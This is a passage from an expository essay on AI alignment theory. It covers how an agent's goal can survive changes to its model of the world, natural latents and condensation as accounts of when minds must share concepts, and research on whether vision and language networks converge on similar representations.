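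Pärnpuu also thinks that the ontology identification problem is several problems. Some changes are in granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more detail, as when particles replace atoms. Others are in context. For example, a robot that points at things may discover that people in another country find pointing insulting. The robot describes the gesture in the same detail as before, but now has a reason to avoid it. De Blanc's corridor example involves a change in granularity that is easy to handle because both models contain cells.

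### Goals that the agent learns

The objection to hand-written definitions of diamond also applies to de Blanc's hand-made ontologies. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* argues that any agent people actually build will have to use a learned model of utility, u_θ(x), where x represents a state of the world and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. The environment or the designers provide the training data, which are pairs of states and utilities. Because the model is learned, experience can change the agent's goal, for better or worse.

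Training may avoid a sudden crisis, because the representation and the goal can change together in small steps. But u_θ takes x as its input, so if the agent starts to represent states differently, the old parameters may give meaningless results. The designers could retrain the parameters on new examples, but they would have to label those examples correctly, which the vault's owners could not do for an undetectable fake.

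Some recent systems learn their ontology and their goal at the same time. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The system knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It extracts objects, types, properties and relations from what it observes, and writes a program that predicts how they change. It also keeps a list of possible goals and a second program that calculates the reward. If it decides that two objects are really one, it can rewrite both programs. It can risk this because the environment determines the reward, so evidence should eventually reveal a wrong guess about the goal. The corridor agent has no such check, because nothing outside it determines its reward.

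*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of an agent that revises its model of what causes what, also gives its agent a way to track success. The agent values an action partly for its immediate payoff and partly for the information it brings. One variable in the model stands for utility, and the paper calls it "perhaps reasonable" to assume that the agent can always observe this variable, although the mathematics does not require it. The assumption is natural for someone who is learning which foods she enjoys. For a goal about diamonds, it would mean that the agent had a perfect diamond detector, so its new theories of physics could hardly put the goal at risk.

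### Valuing computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, look for an ontology that no discovery in physics could overturn. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each with its own set of physical states, so a paperclip maximiser could think in terms of quantum fields if that helped it to predict. Each hypothesis could include a map from its physical states to paperclips, much like φ. But once a hypothesis contains such a map, adding strange laws about paperclips makes it only slightly more complex, so the agent would have to take those laws seriously. Their example is a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red.

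Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations instead of physical states. A hypothesis in their theory describes how the outputs of programs relate to the state of the universe. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if its physical state depends on what the program outputs. Suppose a lamp has a 90% chance of being on if a certain program outputs 1, and a 30% chance if it outputs 0. The gap is 60 percentage points, so under the transform the probability that the program is not running can be at most 40%. The agent must start with no fixed probabilities for the program's output, so the theory uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

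To build a diamond maximiser on this plan, the designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as quantum mechanics without relativity. The agent then works out whether the universe runs the computations that simulate this theory, and how much diamond the simulated history contains. If it later discovers something smaller than quarks, it only has to check whether the new physics still runs the old computations. Kosoy and Appel had not determined what to do if the chosen theory involves chance.

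In the discussion below the paper, a co-author explains that the theory solves ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. This protects the goal from discoveries in physics, but anyone who wants actual stones may not accept the assertion. Under that ontology, a computer running the right simulation would seem to count as much as a diamond mine. The designers also still have to define diamond. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition based on chemical properties and one based on molecular structure might agree in our universe but differ in others, as on Twin Earth, and that neither is the single right choice.

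A stranger consequence is the monotonicity principle, on which running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It must rank having both experiences at least as high as having either one, and having neither as the worst outcome. The worst outcome is therefore death for a selfish agent, and the destruction of everything they care about for other agents. Adding a separate world full of suffering can't count as a loss. Most people would disagree. A year later, the same author called this the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. Several readers had trouble with the mathematics. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast episode, explains the theory in conversation.

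*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) returns to translation between ontologies and defines an exact version of it. An ontology there is a function λ that gives each case x a list of numbers, one for each feature. If a person's ontology is λ and an AI's is λ̂, a linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ for which

Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x) for every case x.

Suppose an office manager thinks in terms of the number of paperclips in a box, while the AI records steel and plastic clips separately. Adding the AI's two numbers always gives hers, so Ψ exists, and any goal she states about the number of clips carries over to the AI's model. If the AI instead records only the total weight of the box, and the clips vary in weight, two boxes can weigh the same but contain different numbers of clips, so no function of the weight, linear or otherwise, gives the right number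 for both.

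## Under what conditions must two minds share a concept?

The office manager has to see both models before she can check whether her goal about the number of clips carries over to the AI's model. The designers of a machine that keeps learning want to know in advance which of their concepts it will still contain. They could know this if any mind that predicted the same observations had to contain certain concepts in some form. Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has tried to find out when that is true.

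### Two claims about the world and about minds

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, combines a claim about the world with a claim about minds. The claim about the world is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. Each of the cat's hairs also disturbs the air as it moves, but noise drowns out that disturbance long before it reaches the mouse. Wentworth argues in a set of slides that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. That seems right, because if the fall of a stone depended noticeably on the position of every atom in it, nobody could have discovered a law by dropping stones.

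The claim about minds is that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries, and that human concepts are mostly such summaries. This could be false even if the claim about the world is true. One mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only the speed multiplied by the temperature. Both summaries are short, but the second mind could not tell a slow, hot gear from a fast, cool one.

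Language gives some evidence that people, at least, share their summaries. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures. Someone learning an arbitrary way of sorting them into "dog" and "not dog" would need to be told the answer for practically every picture, yet toddlers learn the word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *Natural Latents* (2025) that a child must therefore have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. The argument doesn't show where the candidates come from, though. Quine would have attributed them partly to an inborn sense of similarity, which a machine might not have.

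### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell, his co-author, prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. Suppose that both agents open cartons that contain two boxes of paperclips each. The clips in a carton are either all steel or all plastic, and both kinds are equally common. Each box contains 98, 99, 100 or 101 clips, with equal probability and independently of the other box. Let X₁ be what the agents find in one box and X₂ what they find in the other. The theorem has these assumptions:

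1. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
2. They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
3. Each agent's latent variable Λ fully explains any connection between the boxes, so that in the agent's own model P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Alice's latent variable is the material. Once she knows that a carton's clips are steel, she learns nothing more about one box by opening the other. Bob's latent variable is the machine that filled the carton. It also mediates between the boxes, since machines 1 and 2 pack steel clips, machines 3 and 4 pack plastic ones, and the machines don't differ in any other way that affects the boxes.

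Only Alice's latent variable has a further property, redundancy, which means that each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

She can identify the material from either box, but not the machine, because a box of steel clips could have come from machine 1 or machine 2. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, since anyone who knows the machine can work out the material. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds whenever Alice has a natural latent, whatever mediating latent variable Bob uses. With two observables, the reason is as follows.

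1. Suppose that some value of Bob's latent variable leaves the material open, with a 70% chance of steel and a 30% chance of plastic.
2. Bob's latent variable mediates, so given this value the two boxes are independent.
3. Bob must therefore expect one steel box and one plastic box with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.
4. But Alice is certain that mixed cartons never occur, and Bob makes the same predictions as she does.
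5. In general, the chance of a mixed carton is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of steel. This is zero only if p is 0 or 1, so every value of Bob's latent variable determines the material.

No property weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Alice's latent variable is a function of whatever Bob uses. Bob could use the entire contents of the first box as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows everything about the first box, he can't learn anything more about it from the second. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of the first box alone. Bob could equally use the second box, so her variable must also be a function of that box alone, and redundancy is the requirement that both hold. Alice still needs mediation as a separate assumption, because otherwise she could use a constant, such as "this is a carton", which is a function of anything but explains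 nothing.

A natural latent contains the least information of any variable that mediates between the observables, and the most that can be learned from every observable separately. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds will therefore often use natural latents. A mind with limited memory has reason to keep the smallest summary that still lets it predict one thing from another, and a mind that sometimes misses an observation has reason to rely on information that it can also get from other observations. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, and the step from the theorem to the claim about minds remains unproved.

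### Coins and gases

Real observations rarely determine anything exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures error by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times.

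The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches of flips, because the batches are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so these nearly fair coins make up about 6% of the possibilities. Each leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the median, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all possible coins. The exact figure is 0.058 bits.

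According to the theorem, the uncertainty about the median that remains once Carol knows the bias is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. Before she knew the bias, she had 1 bit of uncertainty about the median, so the bias removes at least 88% of it. The theorem's bound is cautious, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

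The median is not a natural latent. A batch with 510 heads and one with 900 have the same median, but they would lead us to expect very different second batches. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Alice has to round the bias because the two halves won't agree on the third decimal place, but if she rounds it too coarsely, some of the connection between the halves remains unexplained.

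A looser definition of redundancy avoids the rounding by requiring only that she can learn as much about the latent variable from either half as from both. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent exists in this looser sense, one also exists in the strict sense. They later found a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

Temperature is a more physical example. When a flask of gas has settled to an even temperature, we can estimate that temperature very precisely from any small region containing billions of molecules. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one such region from those in another far away, because collisions have scrambled any other connection. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent between the two regions.

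Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on which parts we compare. If a sliding, insulated piston separates two gases, they settle at the same pressure but may stay at different temperatures. Pressure is then a natural latent between the two gases, while temperature is a natural latent only between regions of the same gas.

This is encouraging for the agent in de Blanc's example, which had to keep a region of space at a certain temperature but whose goal was defined in terms of atoms that its new quantum model didn't contain. If the new model predicts the same observations of two parts of that region as the old one did, and fully explains the connection between them, its latent variables must determine the temperature, even if they include no atoms. De Blanc looked for a translation after the agent had adopted the new model, but the theorem implies that one exists for any new model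 that meets these conditions, even before anyone knows what that model is. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to survive theories that nobody has thought of yet.

### From single things to kinds

One robin is a poor guide to what robins are typically like, because it may have lost a leg or have unusual plumage. But an ornithologist who randomly splits 20,000 robins into two halves can estimate the typical weight, colouring and genes from either half. Once she knows what is typical, she learns very little about one half by studying the other, unless some birds in one half are closely related to birds in the other. The typical features of robins can therefore be an approximate natural latent, even if both halves include birds that are hard to classify. This fits Boyd's view that a kind can be real and still have borderline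 members.

Whether a particular object belongs to a kind is a different latent variable, whose observables are the object's own features. In the factory with the bleggs and rubes, the category mediates between colour and shape because the two features are independent within each group. But the category is far from redundant, since neither feature alone determines it. If 95% of bleggs and 5% of rubes are blue, seeing the colour reduces the worker's uncertainty about the category from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. Seeing the shape, which indicates the correct category 90% of the time, reduces it to 0.47 bits.

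If the objects had twenty features, each as reliable as shape, and she divided the features into two sets of ten, either set would leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty. A category is therefore close to a natural latent if it has many features that each indicate the rest, as gold and robins do. This resembles Slater's condition for a stable cluster. Having many such features also makes the choice among them matter less, since almost any ten would reveal the category.

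This account seems circular. The ornithologist needs to know which birds are robins to find their typical features, but she needs those features to tell which birds are robins. Standard clustering methods deal with this by alternating between sorting the birds and re-estimating each kind's typical features. For example, she might have six birds that are 10, 11, 12, 24, 25 and 26 cm long, and start with the bad guess that there are two kinds, typically 11 and 12 cm long.

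1. She puts each bird with the closer guess. The birds of 10 and 11 cm go into one group and the other four into the second.
2. She calculates the average length in each group, which gives 10.5 and 21.75 cm.
3. She sorts the birds again by these averages, and the 12 cm bird moves to the first group.
4. The averages are now 11 and 25 cm, and sorting again changes nothing.

A different first guess can lead to a different result, but usually only a few results are stable. Wentworth expects the same of concepts in general, so minds would choose from a small set of options that the world provides.

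### Would "paperclip" pass?

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to paperclips, but we can try. If we randomly divided all the clips in the world's office drawers into two halves, we could estimate the typical length, typical weight and proportion made of steel from either half. Once we knew these figures, examining clips in one half would teach us little about clips in the other, as long as we ignored clips from the same box. So the typical features of office paperclips are probably an approximate natural latent.

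However, someone had to choose the clips before dividing them. A machine that clusters small objects by shape and material would probably find the double loops of steel wire by itself, because they are very common and don't look like staples. It would be less likely to put plastic clips and owl-shaped ones in the same group, unless it also clustered objects by how people use them.

People's behaviour makes the human category easier to find. Two large groups of office workers would sort the same drawer in nearly the same way, so a machine could learn the category from either group. Wentworth makes a similar argument about laws. People could change a law if enough of them agreed, but for now many police officers and courts apply the same one, so an alien that studied them would have to represent it. A machine therefore has a good reason to form our category if it has to predict what office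 workers do, but not if it only has to predict how wire bends.

Two minds could agree completely about the typical features of paperclips and still disagree about whether a clip a micrometre long is a paperclip, because neither half of the drawers contains one and office workers have no habit of sorting them. "Paperclip" seems to pass the test as a summary of ordinary clips. But a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can needs a rule for objects unlike any in the drawers, and the natural latent doesn't provide one.

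### How much do the assumptions exclude?

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two observables, but people would want to share concepts with a machine that predicts much better than they do. The requirement does allow the machine to know far more about everything else. Wentworth concedes that the theorem can fail when the two agents' predictions differ slightly, although it tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. It can fail because entropy can change a great deal when probabilities change very little. For instance, a one-in-a-million chance of being uncertain by ten million bits adds 10 bits of entropy. A variant of the theory that uses computer programs as hypotheses, as AIXI does, avoids this problem.

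The agents must also divide the world in the same way. In a long 2023 review of Wentworth's work, three researchers objected that his definitions depended on the choice of variables. He replied that physics strongly favours some divisions because things mostly affect their neighbours, so it would make no sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant places. The reviewers were not convinced, since physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all the positions. Wentworth's reply works well for two boxes or two regions of a flask, where the parts are plainly separate, but it is less clear what it implies for finer divisions.

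Even when both agents meet these conditions, a natural latent may not exist. Consider three flips of a coin of unknown bias.

1. A natural latent would have to be a function of the first flip, so it is either constant or equivalent to that flip.
2. It can't be the first flip, because the second flip doesn't reveal how the first one landed.
3. It can't be a constant, because the flips are connected. If every bias is equally likely, heads on the first flip raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

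Many everyday concepts have a similar problem at a small scale. A single atom of a dog is not enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, but a large enough piece is. Wentworth agrees that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. He would like to require only that most small random samples of the atoms be enough to identify the dog, but he has not found a working version of this condition.

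The theorem also doesn't show that human concepts are natural latents, and "tree" may not be one. In a forest of firs and acacias, two firs have more in common than being trees, so knowing what all trees have in common doesn't make the individual trees independent. "Fir" might be a natural latent among the firs and "acacia" among the acacias, with "tree" summarising what the two groups share.

When a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information, but not that anyone can find it. A photograph of spilled paperclips determines how many there are, but somebody still has to count them. Reviewers complained that Wentworth's results didn't explain how minds encode their summaries, and he accepted this. Wentworth and Lorell also admit that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

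Another difficulty is that the wrong concept may be natural too. One reader pointed out that "seems good but is actually bad" could be as natural as "good". If so, the owners of the guarded diamond couldn't tell a direct translator from a human simulator by looking for natural latents, because what people will believe about the vault may also affect many different observations.

The reviewers also complained that most of the theorems concerned infinitely large systems and that nobody had run a major experiment after three years of work. Wentworth largely agreed about the theorems and said he was trying to find the right theory before producing a polished defence of it. The 2025 theorem partly answers the first complaint, because it applies to finite systems and gives its errors in bits. Testing whether minds learn natural latents still requires evidence from people and trained networks.

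### An objection from physics

A critic with a background in physics and its philosophy argued in 2026 that Wentworth's hypothesis repeats an old mistake about science. She accepted the theorem but denied that the important features of the world will generally be natural latents that any intelligent observer would find. Philosophers once hoped to derive each higher-level theory in physics from a more basic one, but this has proved difficult even in the standard example of deriving the laws of heat from the motion of molecules.

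Entropy in physics measures how many arrangements of the molecules are compatible with what someone has measured. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist divides the possibilities into small cells and counts them. The laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be, so the critic concludes that the observer partly chooses the higher-level description.

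The choice matters less for temperature than this suggests. Halving every cell doubles the count, which adds one bit to the entropy whatever the energy of the gas. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. A physicist could also choose to measure a different quantity, but most arbitrary quantities would fail the theorem's test, which requires that each region of the gas reveal the quantity and that the regions be independent once we know it.

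The critic also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas it is related to the motion of molecules, but the light inside a hot oven also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines temperature as molecular motion, but not for natural latents, because f₁ and f₂ can be different functions. For example, f₁ can calculate the oven's temperature from the speeds of the air molecules, and f₂ from the colours of the light.

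Her examples from other parts of physics are harder to answer. To show that Newton's theory of gravity is a limiting case of Einstein's, physicists had to restate Newton's theory in a geometric form he never used. Treating light as rays works well for lenses, but it predicts infinite brightness along the lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool. Treating light as waves removes the infinity, but physicists need special approximations to work out the pattern. She suggests that physics may be a patchwork of theories for different scales, in which case no single set of concepts would serve every observer.

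Wentworth and Lorell can reply that a new theory only has to agree with the old one where the old one predicted correctly. That preserves many concepts within their usual range. But an observer that works at another scale, or with other senses, may not predict the same observables, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Franklin-Hall's inquirers, who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge, illustrate the same possibility. The critic adds that similarities between trained networks may reflect the human photographs and texts they all learned from.

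### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also aims to explain when minds will agree on concepts, but it covers many concepts at once. Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. According to *Elementary condensation*, the claim is roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a set of data are, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them.

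The name "condensation" suggests a contrast with compression. According to *Condensation and relevance*, both save space, but compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate droplets, so someone with a typical question needs to look up only a small part of the information.

Eisenstat's theory allows a latent variable Y_A for every set A of observables, where Y_A contributes to exactly the observables in A. A model's score for a set of observables B is

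score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | the latent variables above Y_A), where the sum runs over every A that shares a member with B.

H is the entropy in bits, and the latent variables above Y_A are those that contribute to everything in A and to something else. The score is roughly how much information someone has to look up to answer any question about B. It can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observables.

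In Alice's cartons, the material takes 1 bit and the number of clips in each box takes 2 bits. Three models of a carton make the same predictions but have different scores.

| What the model stores | Score for box 1 | Score for box 2 | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in a single record | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Box 1 in full, then the number of clips in box 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The material and the two numbers, separately | 3 | 3 | 5 |
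| Lowest possible score | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Only the model that stores the material separately has the lowest possible score in every column, so it is a perfect condensation. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* applies the same idea to 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. One model has separate latent variables for each group's position, each cluster's position and the clusters' common shape. It scores much better on most sets of points than a model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones.

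Eisenstat proves that two agents' perfect condensations of the same observables must agree. For each latent variable taken together with all those above it, each agent can calculate the other's version from its own. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent variable contributes to all the observables. Condensation also covers hierarchies, so it can represent "fir" and "acacia" with "tree" above both.

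A score that favours models needing fewer stored variables to answer each question can separate concepts that a natural latent would leave mixed together. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, so someone who knows a gear's temperature and the product of its temperature and speed has the same information as someone who knows the temperature and the speed. Suppose two thermometers depend only on the temperature and two counters only on the speed. A model that stores the product instead of the speed also needs the temperature to answer a question about the counters, so it scores worse than one that stores the speed.

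Perfect condensations are probably rare, because they require every observable to determine all the latent variables that contribute to it. Eisenstat therefore has a more general result for imperfect scores, which *Research directions in condensation* calls the objectivity theorem. It allows for information leaking into neighbouring concepts. One mind might store the fact that birds have feathers under "bird", while another stores it separately under "robin" and "wren". The theorem could then only match a concept in one mind with a group of concepts in the other.

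The result also applies only to minds that have a reason to keep all the scores low. All three models of the carton score 5 for both boxes together, so an agent that only had to answer questions about whole cartons could use any of them and would have no reason to store the material separately.

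## Do trained networks divide the world as people do?

Large neural networks learn under more varied demands than an agent that only answers questions about whole cartons. A language model has to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and a vision model may have to fill in the hidden half of any photograph. Networks may therefore learn to store many of the same things as one another, and as people. Researchers can check this more directly in networks than in people, because they can read every number a network computes.

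When a network processes a picture of a robin, each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. This list is the layer's representation of the picture, and it places the picture at a point in a space. Thingspace has a dimension for every property, but training determines the dimensions of this space. The 17th number in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so researchers compare how the points lie relative to one another.

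### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the events that produce them are the world outside. The idea resembles Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, but the argument for it relies mainly on measurements.

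To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions. Suppose there are five pictures and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each model places them along a line.

| Item | Position in the vision model | Two nearest items | Position in the language model | Two nearest items | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
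| Robin | 0 | Sparrow, penguin | 2 | Sparrow, penguin | 2 |
| Sparrow | 1 | Robin, penguin | 3 | Robin, penguin | 2 |
| Penguin | 4 | Sparrow, robin | 0 | Robin, sparrow | 2 |
| Staple | 10 | Paperclip, penguin | 20 | Paperclip, sparrow | 1 |
| Paperclip | 12 | Staple, penguin | 21 | Staple, sparrow | 1 |

The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

score = (1/n) × Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

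where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours considered, and N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models. Here the models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. That sounds high, but two unrelated models would share k / (n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is half of them in this case. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, the chance level is only about 1%.

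Huh and colleagues used this measure on 78 vision models and a set of place photographs. The models that did well on many visual tasks were much alike, while the weaker ones differed from one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The match was closest for vision models that had learned from pictures paired with text, and it weakened after further training to sort pictures into fixed classes.

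Huh and colleagues explain this by arguing that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to learn them. They also report an experiment by other researchers in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to caption pictures and answer questions about them. But they acknowledge that different senses convey different information. Someone who feels an object can learn its shape but not its colour, so a network trained on touch might never fully match one trained on photographs.

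### Similarity by chance

Other measures, such as the commonly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole arrangement of points instead of the nearest neighbours. For each network, CKA uses a table of how similar every item is to every other, and it scores the match between the two tables from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common.

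One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. Long lists of random numbers are almost unrelated to one another, so if a wide layer contained only random numbers, each item would be similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else. Any two such layers would produce nearly the same table. With d random numbers for each of n items, CKA is about d / (d + n). For 1,024 items, that is 0.5 if the layers have 1,024 activations and 0.89 if they have 8,192. The neighbour score's chance level doesn't depend on width.

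The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually try every pair, which means 768 pairs for networks with 24 and 32 layers, and report the best match. The best of many scores is higher than a typical one, just as one roll of a die averages 3.5 but the best of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes as follows.

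1. Calculate the best score for the real pairs of pictures and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the picture of the robin might go with the caption for the staple, and calculate the best score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. Call it c.
4. If the real score s is above c, the corrected score is (s − c) / (1 − c). Otherwise it is zero.

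A real score of 0.6 with c at 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2. The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They then calculated the correlation between each kind of score and the language model's ability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| What the measure compares | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
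|---|---|---|
| Tables of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The same tables, without each item's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Whole arrangements, after fitting one onto the other (Procrustes distance, on fewer pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| The 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more alike than chance would explain, on both kinds of measure, so the vision and language models do share something of their overall arrangement. But the trend largely disappears, leaving little evidence that they share more of this arrangement as they improve. Agreement about neighbours still increases with ability, and the researchers found the same for models that process video. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, on which networks converge on which things are near which. This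 is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

### Which things are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on how similar they are. Either difference could explain why the trend disappeared under CKA.

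They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. In the example, the vision model's tree links robin to sparrow, sparrow to penguin, penguin to staple, and staple to paperclip. The language model's tree links penguin to robin, robin to sparrow, sparrow to staple, and staple to paperclip. The two trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

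On the same 204 pairs of models, the corrected tree score generally rose with the models' size, much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores ranked the pairs in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.968). You et al. conclude that the models' agreement about which items are linked extends beyond small neighbourhoods. That may be right, but part of the resemblance between the scores is built in, because the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision model's tree, every link except the one from penguin to staple is of this kind.

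Next, they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. If a link has the length d₁ in one model and d₂ in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, it counts for

w = e^(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. The table compares the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% with how much of the two scores remained on average.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remained | Tree score that remained |
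|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall, as You and colleagues say. The first two rows suggest that the lengths typically differ by only 10 or 20%, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because distances in spaces with thousands of dimensions tend to be similar anyway. The increase with size also weakened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, and this is more telling.

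Two networks could both rank the bulldog clip as the item in the drawer most similar to the paperclip, yet only one of them might classify it as a paperclip, so agreement about similarity doesn't settle where a category ends. The test items were also ordinary pictures from Wikipedia, so the results don't show what the networks would do with a clip a micrometre long.

Two agents can also share a natural latent without agreeing about neighbours. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, one agent can calculate its summary from the other's, but the two may place things at different distances. A change of units loses no information, yet it changed the dolphin's nearest neighbour from the salmon to the cow. For this reason, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations should state which changes count as mere redescription.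 If stretching one dimension counts, even the list of nearest neighbours isn't a fact about the representation.

### Do the answers depend on what networks share?

Networks could also have similar representations but use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) examined this in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. Most comparisons used 14 of the models, giving 91 pairs.

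The researchers divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models therefore seem to encode a problem similarly but produce their answers differently.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This is hard to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis, which would lead us to expect the most agreement where models represent the world successfully. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they say this explanation needs a separate test.

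The models were more alike before training, when their parameters were still random, than afterwards, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. These scores lack the shuffling correction, and layers this wide can score highly by chance. But the neighbour scores also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435, and chance would account for only about 1% there. Shuffling can't remove this kind of similarity, which comes from giving the same texts to networks of similar design. Two prompts that share many words probably end up close together in any such network, trained or not.

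Comparisons between vision and language models are better evidence of learning because a picture of a robin and the caption "a robin on a fence" have nothing in common as data. There is therefore no reason to expect untrained networks to give the picture and the caption matching neighbours.

Usama and Chang also asked whether the shared part of the representations affects the models' answers. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, and used the probe on another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions that the probe relied on from a model's activations. This changed only 1.5% of the model's answers on the few problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that at least ten had solved. They conclude that most of what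 the models share has no causal role in producing answers.

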